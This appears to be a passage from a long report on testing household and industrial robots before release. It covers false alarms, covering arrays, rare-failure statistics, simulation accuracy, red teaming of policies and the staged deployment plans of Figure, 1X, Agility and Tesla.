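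A robot can also complete its task and still do something dangerous. *SAFE* counts any completed task as a success, so training lowers the failure score even for runs in which the arm breaks something on the way. Most of the unsafe runs in Fan and colleagues' pooled results were successes, so even a perfect detector of task failure would have missed them. A monitor for the bleach would have to detect the danger itself, not just task failure.

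False alarms are also a problem. Suppose a household robot attempts 50 tasks a day and succeeds at 45. A monitor that catches 90% of failures and wrongly stops 10% of successes would raise nine alarms a day, half of them false, and miss a failure every other day. People tend to ignore alarms that are wrong half the time.

### Where safety still depends on the policy

The table sorts the main hazards by what a safeguard needs in order to prevent them.

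| Hazard | Safeguard | Does safety depend on the policy's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Arm strikes someone in a shared aisle | Distance monitoring and a stop | No, if the sensors detect people reliably |
| Arm presses too hard with a blunt, padded surface | Force and pressure limits | No |
| Humanoid falls on someone | Controlled stop, sitting down or a wheeled base | Partly, if the policy chooses the posture |
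| Robot knocks over a glass or cuts someone with a knife | Filter with accurate information about objects | Largely |
| Robot injures someone while lifting them | Force limits that still allow lifting | Yes |
| Robot pours bleach into a cup | Keeping bleach out of reach | Yes, once the robot can reach it |

The objection therefore holds for a large and commercially important group of robots. A fixed arm behind a fence, or a slow wheeled robot with limited strength and a well-tested scanner, can have a very brittle policy and still be reasonably safe for the people around it. Requiring its maker to test many combinations of lighting and camera position would do little to prevent injuries, though customers might want the results. Testing the safeguards under changed conditions makes more sense for such machines, especially any safeguards that rely on cameras.

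The fourth premise holds for robots whose work brings them into contact with people or gives them access to sharp, hot or poisonous things. No existing safeguard covers those hazards without information about what the policy is doing, and the monitors that supply that information become less reliable in unfamiliar conditions, as policies do. A general-purpose home robot would both come into contact with people and have access to dangerous things. Its maker could remove much of the danger by making it small, slow and weak and by keeping it away from the stove and the medicine cabinet, but each restriction would also give people less reason to buy it.

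## What tests before release can and cannot show

When a robot lifts people or handles bleach, its safety depends partly on how its policy behaves in unfamiliar conditions. The fifth premise of the argument is that tests before release can measure this behavior well enough to guide a decision. This is hard to do because conditions combine in too many ways to try them all, the worst failures may be too rare to turn up in a test, and tests in simulation may not predict what a physical robot will do.

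### Too many combinations to try

For VLA-GAUGE, Xiao and colleagues collected conditions that earlier researchers had varied and kept those reported in at least two studies. This left 11 factors, including the camera, the lighting and the background. Eleven factors form 55 pairs, 165 triples, and 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 possible sets in total, from single factors to all 11 together.

Those figures assume that each factor is either normal or changed. Three settings per factor (normal, mildly changed and severely changed) would give 3¹¹ = 177,147 different scenes, and testing each scene 50 times would take nearly nine million runs. Xiao and colleagues' factors have 268 settings altogether, or about 24 per factor.

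Software engineers deal with the same problem with covering arrays. A covering array is a set of tests in which every pair of settings, or every triple, appears at least once. It can be small because each test covers many pairs at once. The table shows one for a robot that has to put a cup in a sink.

| Test | Light | Camera | Cup | Worktop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bright | Straight | Usual place | Plain |
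| 2 | Bright | Tilted | Moved | Patterned |
| 3 | Dim | Straight | Moved | Patterned |
| 4 | Dim | Tilted | Usual place | Patterned |
| 5 | Dim | Tilted | Moved | Plain |

Four factors with two settings each give 16 possible scenes and 24 pairs of settings, and these five tests include all the pairs. For light and camera, for example, test 1 combines bright light with a straight camera, test 2 bright with tilted, test 3 dim with straight, and tests 4 and 5 dim with tilted.

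The saving grows with the number of factors. Eleven factors with two settings each give 2,048 possible scenes, but seven tests can cover every pair and 12 can cover every triple. With three settings each, 15 tests can cover every pair.

However, a robot could pass all five tests in the table and still fail when all four conditions change, because no test changes all four at once. No test moves only the cup, either. Tests 2 to 5 each change three conditions, so if the robot fails one of them, the tester has to undo the changes one at a time to find the cause. Sawada and Kasahara's joint test of six changes has the same limitation.

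A covering array also includes only the settings that someone listed. Testing the extremes may not reveal the worst case, because a larger change can do less harm than a smaller one, as with some camera changes in *RoboCasa-Shift*. Changes that begin partway through a task need their own entries, since they can have very different effects from the same changes made before the task starts.

A robot may pass a test by luck, so each test needs to be run more than once. Software usually needs only one run per test because it gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. If a combination of conditions makes a robot fail one time in ten, a single run will miss the problem 90% of the time, and it takes 29 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Running each of the 12 tests that cover every triple 29 times would take 348 runs, which is still only a few days' work for one robot.

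Xiao and colleagues had only 15 combinations to test in their search for severe ones, because they added factors in a fixed order, from least to most harmful. They never tested most pairs on their own, and they acknowledge that screening too aggressively can miss important dependencies. Their method suits a tester who wants a few severe cases, while a covering array is better at finding pairs of changes that look harmless separately.

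Testing all the changes together also takes few extra runs once the single-change tests exist. Sawada and Kasahara's six single changes took 2,400 runs at each level of severity, and the joint condition added only 400. The number of combinations is therefore manageable if the aim is to find failures that happen fairly often.

### Failures too rare to see

The robot in Rachman and colleagues' example gets one movement in 100 wrong. A test would quickly reveal this, because the robot has about a 95% chance of making at least one mistake in its first 300 movements. A robot that endangers someone once in 10,000 tasks is much harder to catch.

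Let p be the probability of a hazardous failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of completing n of them without a hazardous failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, testers need enough trials that a robot with exactly that rate would get through them cleanly no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

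The answer is about 3/p for small p. The table assumes ten robots working eight hours a day, with each trial taking five minutes, including resetting the scene.

| Rate to rule out | Trials needed with no hazardous failure | Time with ten robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 2.5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 31 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 8.5 years |

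A test that allows for one hazardous failure needs about 47,400 trials to support the claim of 1 in 10,000.

A large company could run the month of trials needed to show a hazardous failure rate of 1 in 10,000 tasks, but that rate may not be safe enough. At 50 tasks a day, a household robot would have a hazardous failure about every 200 days. In the invented example of a kitchen with a child, someone was within reach in 30% of failures and avoided contact in half of those, so the robot would hit a person about once every 3.7 years. If 10,000 families owned one, the robots would hit seven or eight people a day. Showing that the rate is a hundred times lower would take 8.5 years of trials (last row of the table).

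Kalra and Paddock (2016) did a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars did no worse, a developer would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Estimating the cars' actual death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone and would need other methods.

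Robots are easier to test than cars in some ways. A trial takes minutes and needs no public road, and the maker can fill a building with test kitchens. But car makers can use the death rate per mile to compare their cars with human drivers, while robot makers have no equally familiar figure for how often people injure someone they are helping out of bed.

### What 30,000 clean trials leave out

The claim of 1 in 10,000 holds only for the mixture of conditions in the test. Suppose the light was dim in 300 of the 30,000 trials. Those trials rule out only a hazardous failure rate above about 1 in 100 in dim light. In a home where the light is dim half the time, the overall rate could be as high as about 1 in 200 without contradicting the test results.

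The trials also have to be independent, which is hard if they share a room. Suppose testers spread 30,000 trials over ten kitchens and saw no hazardous failures. If 26% of all kitchens had some feature that made the robot dangerous, such as a glossy floor that confused its cameras, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the ten had it. Running more trials in the same ten kitchens would not lower that chance, because the sample would still include only ten kitchens.

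Testers can reduce the number of trials by measuring the policy and its safeguards separately. Suppose a maker wants to show that dangerous movements get past the safeguards less than once in 100,000 tasks. Testing the whole robot would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. The maker could instead show that the policy makes a dangerous movement less than once in 1,000 tasks and that the safeguards miss fewer than 1 in 100 of those movements. With 97.5% confidence in each claim, and so at least 95% in both together, this would take 3,688 ordinary trials and 368 deliberate tests of the safeguards, all without a failure.

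To account for common-cause failures, the maker would have to test the safeguards under the conditions that lead the policy to make dangerous movements, and still run some trials of the whole robot.

### Whether simulation predicts physical performance

Running millions of trials is practical in simulation, so the rare-event problem would shrink if simulated results were trustworthy. However, a simulator might rank policies correctly but get their success rates wrong. If three policies succeed 10%, 20% and 30% of the time in simulation and 60%, 70% and 80% of the time on a physical robot, the correlation is 1, but every prediction is 50 percentage points too low. That simulator would help in choosing a policy, but its success rates would be misleading for deciding whether the policy is safe to release.

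LIBERO does badly even at ranking policies. Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, trained several policies further on LIBERO tasks and ran each one 4,500 times. Nearly all succeeded 90% to 95% of the time, although the same policies ranged from weak to strong on a physical arm. A high LIBERO score is therefore very weak evidence of how well a policy will do on a physical robot.

PolaRiS builds a simulated copy of a real room from a two- to five-minute video. Software turns the video into a three-dimensional model that looks realistic from any angle, and a physics simulator handles movement and contact. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of a person's time and usually less than an hour in total.

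Jain and colleagues compared six simulated scenes with their physical originals, using 20 physical runs and 50 simulated ones for each policy in each scene. The correlation between simulated and physical results averaged 0.9 and was 0.81 in the worst scene. PolaRiS scores also had a correlation of 0.98 with the results from *RoboArena*, which came from many more places. These correlations are strong, but they come from only a few policies and mostly rigid objects. Jain and colleagues write that their method does not entirely replace physical evaluation, and that simulators still handle soft objects and complex contact poorly.

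Their procedure tests a modified copy of each policy, which is a drawback for release testing. Without further training, the policies reacted to small visual differences between the simulation and the real room, and the correlation was too low to rank them accurately. Jain and colleagues therefore trained each policy briefly on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes before testing it in simulation. Testing a modified copy is acceptable when researchers are comparing methods, but a maker would have to show that the copy has the same dangerous behaviors as the version it sells.

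A learned video model is an alternative to a physics simulator. Given a picture of the scene and a series of planned arm positions, it generates the pictures that the robot's cameras would record. The policy uses those pictures to choose its next movements, and the cycle repeats. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google's Veo 2 video model for this purpose and checked its predictions against more than 1,600 physical trials on a two-armed robot.

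The video model accurately ranked eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy in familiar conditions. Choromanski and colleagues then used an image editor to alter the opening picture in four ways and recreated the altered scenes with real objects. For the strongest policy, the video model correctly predicted that extra soft toys would reduce performance least, a coloured cloth on the table would reduce it more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up would reduce it most. The correlation between predicted and physical success rates was 0.86, but this estimate is imprecise because it covers so few conditions.

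The predicted success rates were too low in both familiar and altered conditions. The video model sometimes made objects appear from nowhere while the gripper was touching something else, and it simulated contact with small objects poorly. Each run lasted eight seconds, much shorter than most household jobs, and people had to judge the generated videos. Other video models may be less reliable. When Jain and colleagues tried an open one, Ctrl-World, it generated so many false details during contact that it ranked the policies wrongly.

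These results suggest that simulation is most useful for comparing policies, or versions of one policy, and for finding which conditions cause trouble. That agrees with Xie and colleagues' earlier finding that factors had the same order of difficulty in simulation and on a physical robot. None of this work compares predicted rates of injury or dangerous contact with physical rates. Both kinds of simulator are weakest at modeling contact, so a good correlation for task success does not guarantee that they predict hazards accurately.

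### Correcting simulation with a few physical trials

Testers can use physical trials to measure how wrong a simulator is and adjust for it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this by running some scenes both physically and in simulation, and many more in simulation only. In the simpler version of their method, the estimated success rate is

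average simulated result + average of (physical result − simulated result)

Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of 1,000 scenes run only in simulation. In another 50 scenes run both ways, it succeeds 60% of the time physically and 72% in simulation. The correction is −12 points, so the estimated physical success rate is 58%. The method also produces a confidence interval that is valid even if the simulator is poor, as long as testers sample the scenes at random from the conditions they care about.

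In trials with a small diffusion policy and a version of π0, the method needed 20% to 25% fewer physical runs to get an equally precise answer. That reduction is worthwhile, but testers would still have to do most of the physical runs. If the simulator is too inaccurate, the method doesn't reduce the number of runs at all.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to tasks that need precise handling, using simulated scenes reconstructed from real ones. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) also extends it, by combining simulators with confidence intervals that remain valid however often a tester checks the results. A tester could then stop as soon as the answer was clear. Doing so with ordinary confidence intervals would make the stated confidence level wrong.

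All three methods estimate an average, so they are of little use for rare hazards. Suppose a robot endangers someone once in 10,000 tasks, in a way that the simulator never reproduces. Fifty paired trials would miss the problem 99.5% of the time, and the correction would then be zero. The confidence interval would still be valid, but too wide to support a claim that the hazard occurs once in 10,000 tasks.

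### Predicting failures from edited photographs

Testers can look for the conditions that make a robot fail instead of sampling conditions at random. This is called red teaming, after the military practice of having a team play the enemy. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to natural changes such as new lighting or a different table. Its program, RoboART, is meant to predict, without running the robot under those changes, how much worse it will perform.

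1. It takes photographs from the start of ordinary runs, and an image editor changes one thing in each, for example by adding a person close to the table.
2. The editor makes four versions of each picture. A vision-language model picks the best one or rejects them all.
3. The policy processes 100 edited pictures for each change, and RoboART records the list of numbers with which the policy internally represents each picture.
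4. RoboART measures how far each list is from the most similar lists for training pictures, and flags the picture if the distance exceeds a threshold.
5. The predicted success rate is the share of pictures that it does not flag.

RoboART sets the threshold using the policy's normal success rate. If a policy normally succeeds 65% of the time, RoboART chooses a threshold that about 35% of ordinary pictures exceed. If 90 of the 100 edited pictures exceed it, RoboART predicts a success rate of 10%.

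Majumdar and colleagues tested two policies trained to grasp objects on over 3,000 demonstrations. One was a plain diffusion policy, and the other was a hybrid that also used a conventional motion planner. Both succeeded about 65% of the time in ordinary conditions. They then ran each policy at least 20 times under each of 12 changes: three colours of light, three table colours, four distracting objects, a person near the table and a different table height.

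Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut the hybrid policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing nearby made little difference. One might reasonably have expected the opposite, since the policy had seen objects in many positions. RoboART correctly predicted that the table height would do much more harm than the person. It also predicted that the plain policy would be more vulnerable than the hybrid to blue light.

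The table shows how well RoboART predicted the physical results. The rank correlation measures how well it ordered the 12 changes by difficulty, where 1 is a perfect order. Majumdar and colleagues also repeated the predictions with real photographs of the changed scenes instead of edited ones.

| | Hybrid policy | Plain policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, edited pictures | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average error, edited pictures | 10 points | 19 points |
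| Rank correlation, real pictures | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Average error, real pictures | 20 points | 21 points |

The physical success rates are uncertain too, because each comes from only about 20 runs. Even if the predictions were perfect, chance would produce an average error of up to about 9 points. That could explain most of the error for the hybrid policy but not for the plain one. Using real photographs instead of edited ones did not reduce the errors, so editing was probably not the main source of error, though there were only about 20 real photographs for each change. The weak point seems to be the assumption that a policy fails when a scene looks unfamiliar to it. Monitors based on a similar assumption had the same weakness in Agia's tests.

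Even so, the predictions were accurate enough to guide further training. Majumdar and colleagues collected about 100 new demonstrations under each of the three changes predicted to hurt performance most. Success rates were then two to seven times as high as before under those changes, and two to five times as high under other lighting and table colours, for which they had collected no new demonstrations.

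RoboART cannot detect changes invisible to a camera, such as a full bottle in place of an empty one. It also predicts whether the robot will fail, not whether the failure will be dangerous, and Majumdar and colleagues tested its predictions for only one change at a time. Choromanski and colleagues' video model reveals more about hazards because it generates video of the whole run. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand on the way. When told to close a laptop, it closed it on a pair of scissors lying on the keyboard. The physical robot behaved the same way when the team recreated these scenes with props. However, Choromanski and colleagues report only examples, with no figures for how many hazards the video model missed or invented.

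Red teaming can uncover failures that random trials would take years to find, but it cannot produce a failure rate because the tester deliberately looks for bad cases. If the tester finds none, that may only mean the search was poor.

### What a release test would contain

A usable test would begin with a stated range of operating conditions, which developers of self-driving cars call an operational design domain. For a kitchen robot, it might specify the light level, the maximum object weight, the tasks and whether children may be present. A pass would apply only within that range. Where possible, a simple sensor should be able to check the limits, such as brightness or the weight in the gripper, because a policy cannot be relied on to detect an unfamiliar scene. The robot could then be set not to start when the light is too low.

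Testers would next sample combinations of conditions in proportion to how often they occur. Suppose it is evening in 30% of a robot's working hours, and a lamp casts strong shadows in 90% of evening hours but only 10% of daytime hours. Evening and strong shadows then occur together 27% of the time. A tester who varied the two independently, keeping each at its overall rate, would include them together in only about 10% of trials. To get the proportions right, somebody has to record conditions in a varied sample of real homes, and no benchmark described so far does this. Testers could also use a covering array and red teaming to search for dangerous combinations too rare to appear in the random sample. They should report those results separately, since mixing them into the average would distort it.

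Testers would also count hazardous failures, harmless failures and hazardous successes separately, using definitions fixed in advance. A dummy with force sensors can stand in for a person. The rare-event calculation applies to each count. A maker could then report that its robot succeeded in 88% of trials and had no hazardous outcomes in 30,000. A buyer would learn far more about safety from that than from a success rate of 97% alone.

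The trials should use the whole robot, with its safeguards switched on. Testing the policy alone would miss the benefits of mechanisms outside it, such as the monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, and any new problems they cause, such as the robot freezing while it holds a hot pan. Testers should also record every time a safeguard intervenes. If a safeguard stopped the arm 400 times during a test with no other problems, the robot's safety depends heavily on that safeguard, and testers should test it separately in dim light and clutter.

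Finally, the maker would test again after each update to the model. Further training can change how a policy behaves in conditions the developers did not mean to affect. For example, adding varied camera views to the training data can make a policy worse at the usual viewpoint. Repeating 30,000 trials for every update would take ten robots a month. Simulation is best at ranking versions of a policy, so the maker could use it to reject bad updates early and run physical trials only on versions it intends to release. However, a good result in simulation would not show that the rate of rare hazards had stayed the same.

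### Training to the test

Once a test becomes a condition of sale, developers will train their robots to pass it. A higher score may then reflect familiarity with the test more than general robustness. For example, Fei and colleagues' retraining helped on their own benchmark but not on *LIBERO-Pro2.0*.

If a release test samples kitchens as they really are, a developer who trains a robot to handle that range of kitchens has made a better product. Problems arise when the developer can train on the particular rooms, objects and camera positions that the testers will use. To prevent this, testers can publish the range of conditions and the scoring rules, but draw new scenes for every test and keep them secret until it is over. They could also include some scenes from earlier tests. A robot that does much better in the old scenes than in the new ones has probably learned those particular scenes.

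Even if a test is kept secret, a robot's maker can improve the odds of passing by repeating it. A robot with a hazardous failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a hazardous failure. If its maker can take the test ten times with the same model and report only the best result, the chance of passing at least once rises to 40%. To prevent this, testers would have to register each attempt in advance and count all of them.

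Using fresh scenes takes more work than reusing a fixed set, because testers have to keep finding new kitchens. Even if the scenes stay secret, the test cannot reveal failures in conditions that the testers left out. If no test kitchen has a mirror, developers have no reason to train for mirrors, and the robot may pass every version of the test and still handle mirrors badly.

The fifth premise is therefore strongest for robots that do a limited set of tasks in a place that testers can describe well, such as one company's warehouses. A few months of work there could expose the common weaknesses and support a claim about hazards at the level of 1 in 10,000. For a general-purpose home robot, the same work could justify rejecting a bad policy or choosing the better of two. It could not show that serious injuries would be rare enough across thousands of homes, because evidence at that scale can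 come only from robots already in use.

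## Testing first or releasing in stages

If the rate of serious injuries can be measured only from robots in use, no maker can finish testing before release. Some developers therefore want to put robots to work early, watch them closely and improve them on the job. In a staged release, deployment begins under narrow conditions and close supervision, then widens as evidence accumulates. Anyone who defends the sixth premise, that testing first is worth its cost and delay, has to show that testing first does better than staged release.

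### Four kinds of deployment

"Deployment" can mean anything from a trial with an engineer in the room to a robot left alone with strangers.

In September 2026 Figure reported a trial of humanoids in 30 homes from which it had collected no data beforehand. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) describes the rules. Figure fixed the scoring in advance and used one unchanged version of its Helix 2.5 model for each task. The robot had to collect 13 to 15 toys, fold towels or make a bed, with no credit for partial success. A run also counted as a failure if a person had to intervene for safety. The robots completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to a Russian newspaper column by Леви, *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. The overall score counts both a badly folded towel and a safety intervention as failures, so it cannot show how many of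 the 183 failures were dangerous. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the results are the company's own and have not been peer-reviewed.

A trial like this is itself a test, so requiring a test before it would be nearly circular. An advocate of testing can ask only for enough earlier evidence and safeguards to protect the people in the room.

The case for testing first is also weak when robots work behind barriers, but for a different reason. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that an earlier Figure robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant in 2025, over about 1,250 hours. BMW mentions additional safety barriers and partitions in its own account. If the barriers hold, BMW bears the losses from a brittle policy and can judge for itself whether to accept them.

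In remote-assisted home use, the robot works near a family, and an operator elsewhere takes control for some jobs. The furthest stage is unsupervised use among strangers. Rachman and colleagues imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoids carry coffee and fresh sheets to frail residents. Many of the people within reach of such a robot would have had no say in whether it was brought there.

| Deployment | People within reach | Who is watching | Case for testing first |
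|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised trial | Staff and volunteers | Someone able to stop the robot | Weak, because the trial is a test |
| Work inside a barrier | Technicians | Factory staff | Weak, if the barrier holds |
| Remote-assisted home use | Owners, children, guests | An operator, some of the time | Strong |
| Unsupervised use among strangers | Anyone | Nobody | Strongest |

### Where the companies stood in late 2026

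Agility Robotics (2026) describes its commercial strategy as "establish value in an initial deployment, then expand across a customer's operations". Since 2024, its Digit humanoids have moved more than 100,000 crates at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO, which plans to use them at two more sites from early 2027. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investment firm's analysis of Agility's stock-market filing and investor slides, counts only three robots at the Georgia site. Agility reports more than 65,000 operating hours across all its customers and about 98% accuracy "while on-task" at GXO. Neither Agility nor GXO publishes how often a person has to help the robots.

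Those hours equal about seven and a half years of non-stop work by one robot, enough to expose common faults but too little to measure how often rare injuries happen. The two new sites will start with Digit 4 and later switch to Digit 5, which Agility designed to work without a barrier. The building, the robot and its distance from people may all change within a few years, and each change would make the Georgia results weaker evidence of safety.

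Tesla has begun early production of its Optimus humanoid in California (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). It expects to deliver the first robots to outside customers for industrial jobs around the end of 2027. Elon Musk gave the robot's hands, durability and AI as the reasons for waiting (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*).

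1X has gone furthest in bringing robots into homes. In October 2025, it began taking orders for NEO, a 30-kilogram humanoid that costs $20,000. In *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promise early owners basic autonomy, such as fetching items and opening the door for guests. If NEO can't do a chore on its own, the owner can book a 1X employee, called an Expert, to guide it remotely.

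According to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), customers booked the first year's entire production of 10,000 robots in five days. The first robots went to 1X's own staff, who test them at home, and the company promised to start delivering to customers before the end of 2026. According to Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article, a booking required only a refundable $200 deposit, and some American customers should receive a robot this year, with other countries following from 2027. techAU's *XPENG’s IRON humanoid walks off a new production line* reports that the Chinese carmaker XPeng will likewise use its IRON humanoid in its own stores and campuses before delivering it to customers in 2027.

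All of these companies are releasing robots in stages, at least in outline, but none of the accounts includes a published threshold that a robot must meet before it moves to the next stage.

### The case for learning on the job

Supporters of early release point to how much real homes vary. Each contains different objects in different places, and people keep moving them. According to The Robot Report, Bernt Børnich, the founder of 1X, has argued that the shortage of training data is easier to solve in homes than in factories, and that "more robots mean the fastest path to physical AI". On this view, robots need experience in homes to become robust, and they can't get it if developers keep them in the laboratory until they are.

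Releasing in stages can also expose rare dangers sooner, because more robots are in use. Suppose a dangerous situation comes up once in a million household tasks. Ten test robots, working at the pace assumed earlier for release tests, would take nearly three years on average to meet it once. A thousand robots in homes, each doing 50 tasks a day, would meet it every 20 days on average. Home use will also include situations that even a careful developer didn't think to test.

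During a staged release, supervision is meant to limit harm. The Swiss company Embodied AI (2026) describes this process for AIR, its wheeled factory humanoid. A human operator controls the robot from the first shift, and software learns from recordings of the operator's work until the robot can do the job itself, typically within a month. The operator then stays available for situations the robot hasn't seen. The factory gets useful work throughout, and the robot becomes more independent one job at a time.

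Finally, waiting harms people whom robots could help. In the care home that Rachman and colleagues describe, exhausted staff barely have time to talk to residents, and robots that did the fetching and cleaning would free them to provide care. A 2025 review of 41 studies of robots for older people, cited by Market Business News, found benefits for depression and quality of life, along with concerns about usability and safety. The review covers emotional support as well as physical help, so it is only indirect evidence of the harm that delaying general-purpose robots would cause.

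A simple calculation, counting only injuries, makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose a faulty robot causes r₀ injuries a year, and r₁ once somebody has fixed the fault. Each robot also prevents b injuries a year, for example by sparing carers from heavy lifting. A test would find the fault but delay release by d years, while robots in use would reveal it after T years. For fleets of the same size, testing first leads to fewer injuries if

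(r₀ − r₁) × T > (b − r₁) × d

The left side is the extra harm from using faulty robots until someone notices the fault. The right side is the protection people lose while deployment is delayed. With invented values of r₀ = 0.03, r₁ = 0.01, b = 0.05 and a delay of three months, the right side is 0.01. Testing first is then better if the fault would otherwise go unnoticed for more than six months.

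Supporters of early release expect T to be short because staff watch the first robots closely. But they also want the first fleet to be small, and a rare fault can stay hidden in a small fleet for years. The benefit b matters just as much. A robot that folds towels prevents hardly any injuries, so delaying it mainly deprives people of convenience. Delay does the most harm for robots that lift patients, but their safety also depends most on the policy.

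### Other ways to get experience

Figure's home trial weakens the claim that only deployed robots can supply the missing data. Figure trained two policies for the household tasks, identical except that one had first learned from a large collection of data on human behaviour. In the unfamiliar homes, that policy succeeded in 56% of attempts, compared with 9% for the one trained from scratch. Леви explains that people record their everyday activities for this collection with phones and wearable cameras, and that it grows by about 35 minutes of video every second. Recording people this way puts nobody at risk from a robot. Figure's *Project Go-Big* announces a partnership with Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 homes.

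Tesla has no fleet of Optimus robots gathering data as its cars do, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 of them and have them practise in what it calls an Optimus Academy. If that works, a developer can get a great deal of robot experience without using customers' homes.

Videos of people do not contain the robot's own mistakes, and behavioural cloning is weakest in the situations those mistakes create. Training in an academy captures the robot's mistakes, but only with the rooms and people its designers thought to include. Robots therefore still need some experience in real homes, but these projects suggest that they can start with a much better policy than they would otherwise have.

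### What a remote operator can prevent

NEO's Experts work in the United States and see through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head. According to Smartmania, an Expert can connect only after the owner schedules a session and then admits them by voice or phone. Lights around the robot's ears change colour while a person is in control. 1X promises to blur people in the picture, and owners can mark rooms that the robot may not enter.

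These rules protect privacy, but they also mean that no Expert is watching while NEO works by itself, which is supposed to be its normal mode. The sessions exist to get difficult chores done and collect training data, and they provide little protection against a bad movement outside them. Constant monitoring would be safer, but few families would accept it. Blurring may also make it harder for an operator to see exactly where a child's hand is.

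Even an attentive operator may be too slow. Suppose the picture and the command together take 0.2 seconds to cross the network, and the operator needs 0.8 seconds to react. An arm moving at 1 metre per second would travel a metre before it starts to brake. In Fan and colleagues' simulations, an excessive force would usually have ended by then.

A robot can also become dangerous when it loses its connection to its operator. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* mentions a Tesla humanoid that collapsed on camera in December 2025 after its operator apparently disconnected. A robot needs its own safe response to a lost signal, so testers should cut the connection while the robot is on the stairs or holding something heavy.

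It is unclear how much NEO will depend on its operators. A lawyer's article on Mondaq puts its autonomy at roughly 60% to 70% but gives no source. SlashGear reports that NEO completed no task on its own when the Wall Street Journal spent a day testing it in 2025. Børnich has since said it will do most tasks autonomously in 2026, though not very well at first.

NEO's limits that need no operator protect people better than remote supervision does, which makes them the stronger argument for 1X's first stage. Smartmania reports that 1X blocks cooking at first, which keeps early robots away from hot pans. The robot's tendons restrict the force it can apply by accident, and its low weight reduces the energy of a fall. If it toppled like a stiff pole, it would release about 250 joules, less than a quarter of the figure for Digit 5.

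### People who have not agreed

Børnich describes the first deliveries as a kind of social contract, in which early buyers provide data from their homes so that the robot can improve. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that he also described them as an experimental process. Owners can refuse to share their data, according to Smartmania. But the contract is between 1X and the buyer, and the Mondaq article points out that guests who never agreed to anything will also enter the home. The article discusses recordings, but guests have not agreed to the physical risk either, and a child cannot meaningfully accept recording or physical risk.

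Consent has failed to protect people even when companies obtained it. In 2020, development versions of a Roomba vacuum cleaner photographed the homes of testers who had agreed to data collection. According to Smartmania, contract workers labelling the pictures shared some of them in closed social media groups, including one of a woman on the toilet.

Supporters of early release can reply that nobody obtains consent for every risk in a home. Hosts do not ask visitors to consent to a dog or a gas cooker, and pedestrians do not individually consent to learner drivers. That reply is fair if the robot is about as dangerous as these familiar things. However, people know roughly what dogs and cookers do, while a maker with a new policy has no comparable history to show them. Learner drivers must also meet conditions that the public has set, including supervision at first and a test before driving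 alone.

Care homes are the hardest case because some of the residents who would be harmed by delay have dementia and cannot agree to a trial. Medical researchers who want to enrol such patients need approval from an independent ethics committee. A robot maker could ask for the same kind of review, but this would bring back some of the delay that staged release is supposed to avoid.

### Updates and competition

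1X advertises new abilities with every software update, but an update can also introduce a fault, so evidence about one version may not apply to the next. Starting with a small fleet exposes fewer people to such faults but produces little evidence about each version. Suppose 20 robots each do 50 tasks a day and receive a new model every month. Each version completes about 30,000 tasks, so even a month without a hazardous failure supports only the claim that such failures occur no more than about once in 10,000 tasks. With 1,000 robots, that limit would fall to about one in 500,000, but 1,000 households would be exposed to any fault in the next version.

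A developer can reuse some older evidence if an update, such as a new voice interface, doesn't change the policy. Updating a few robots first and waiting before updating the rest also helps, because it makes each update a staged release.

Commercial pressure discourages this patience. The Robot Report notes that Musk and Brett Adcock, the head of Figure, had announced plans to ship household humanoids by the end of 2026. Agility's largest order, for 1,000 robots, includes warrants (rights to buy shares) that vest as the robots go into use. Nexithon Technologies also reports that GXO has agreements with Agility and a second robot maker, and a letter of intent with a third. A maker that pauses to collect more evidence may lose its customer's next orders to a competitor.

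Competition can also reward caution. Tesla postponed its deliveries, and a robot that damaged one warehouse would be hard to sell to another. GXO's chief executive says his company has yet to earn a return on its humanoids, so it has a reason not to rush. This incentive works best when the buyer is the one harmed by a failure, so it protects guests in a buyer's home less well.

### Waymo and Cruise

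Waymo, Google's sister company, has already released self-driving cars in stages. It began carrying paying passengers near Phoenix in 2018, at first with a safety driver, and opened a driverless service to the public there in 2020. In San Francisco, it carried its own staff without a driver from 2022 and opened the service to everyone in 2024. It began offering the public rides on motorways in late 2025.

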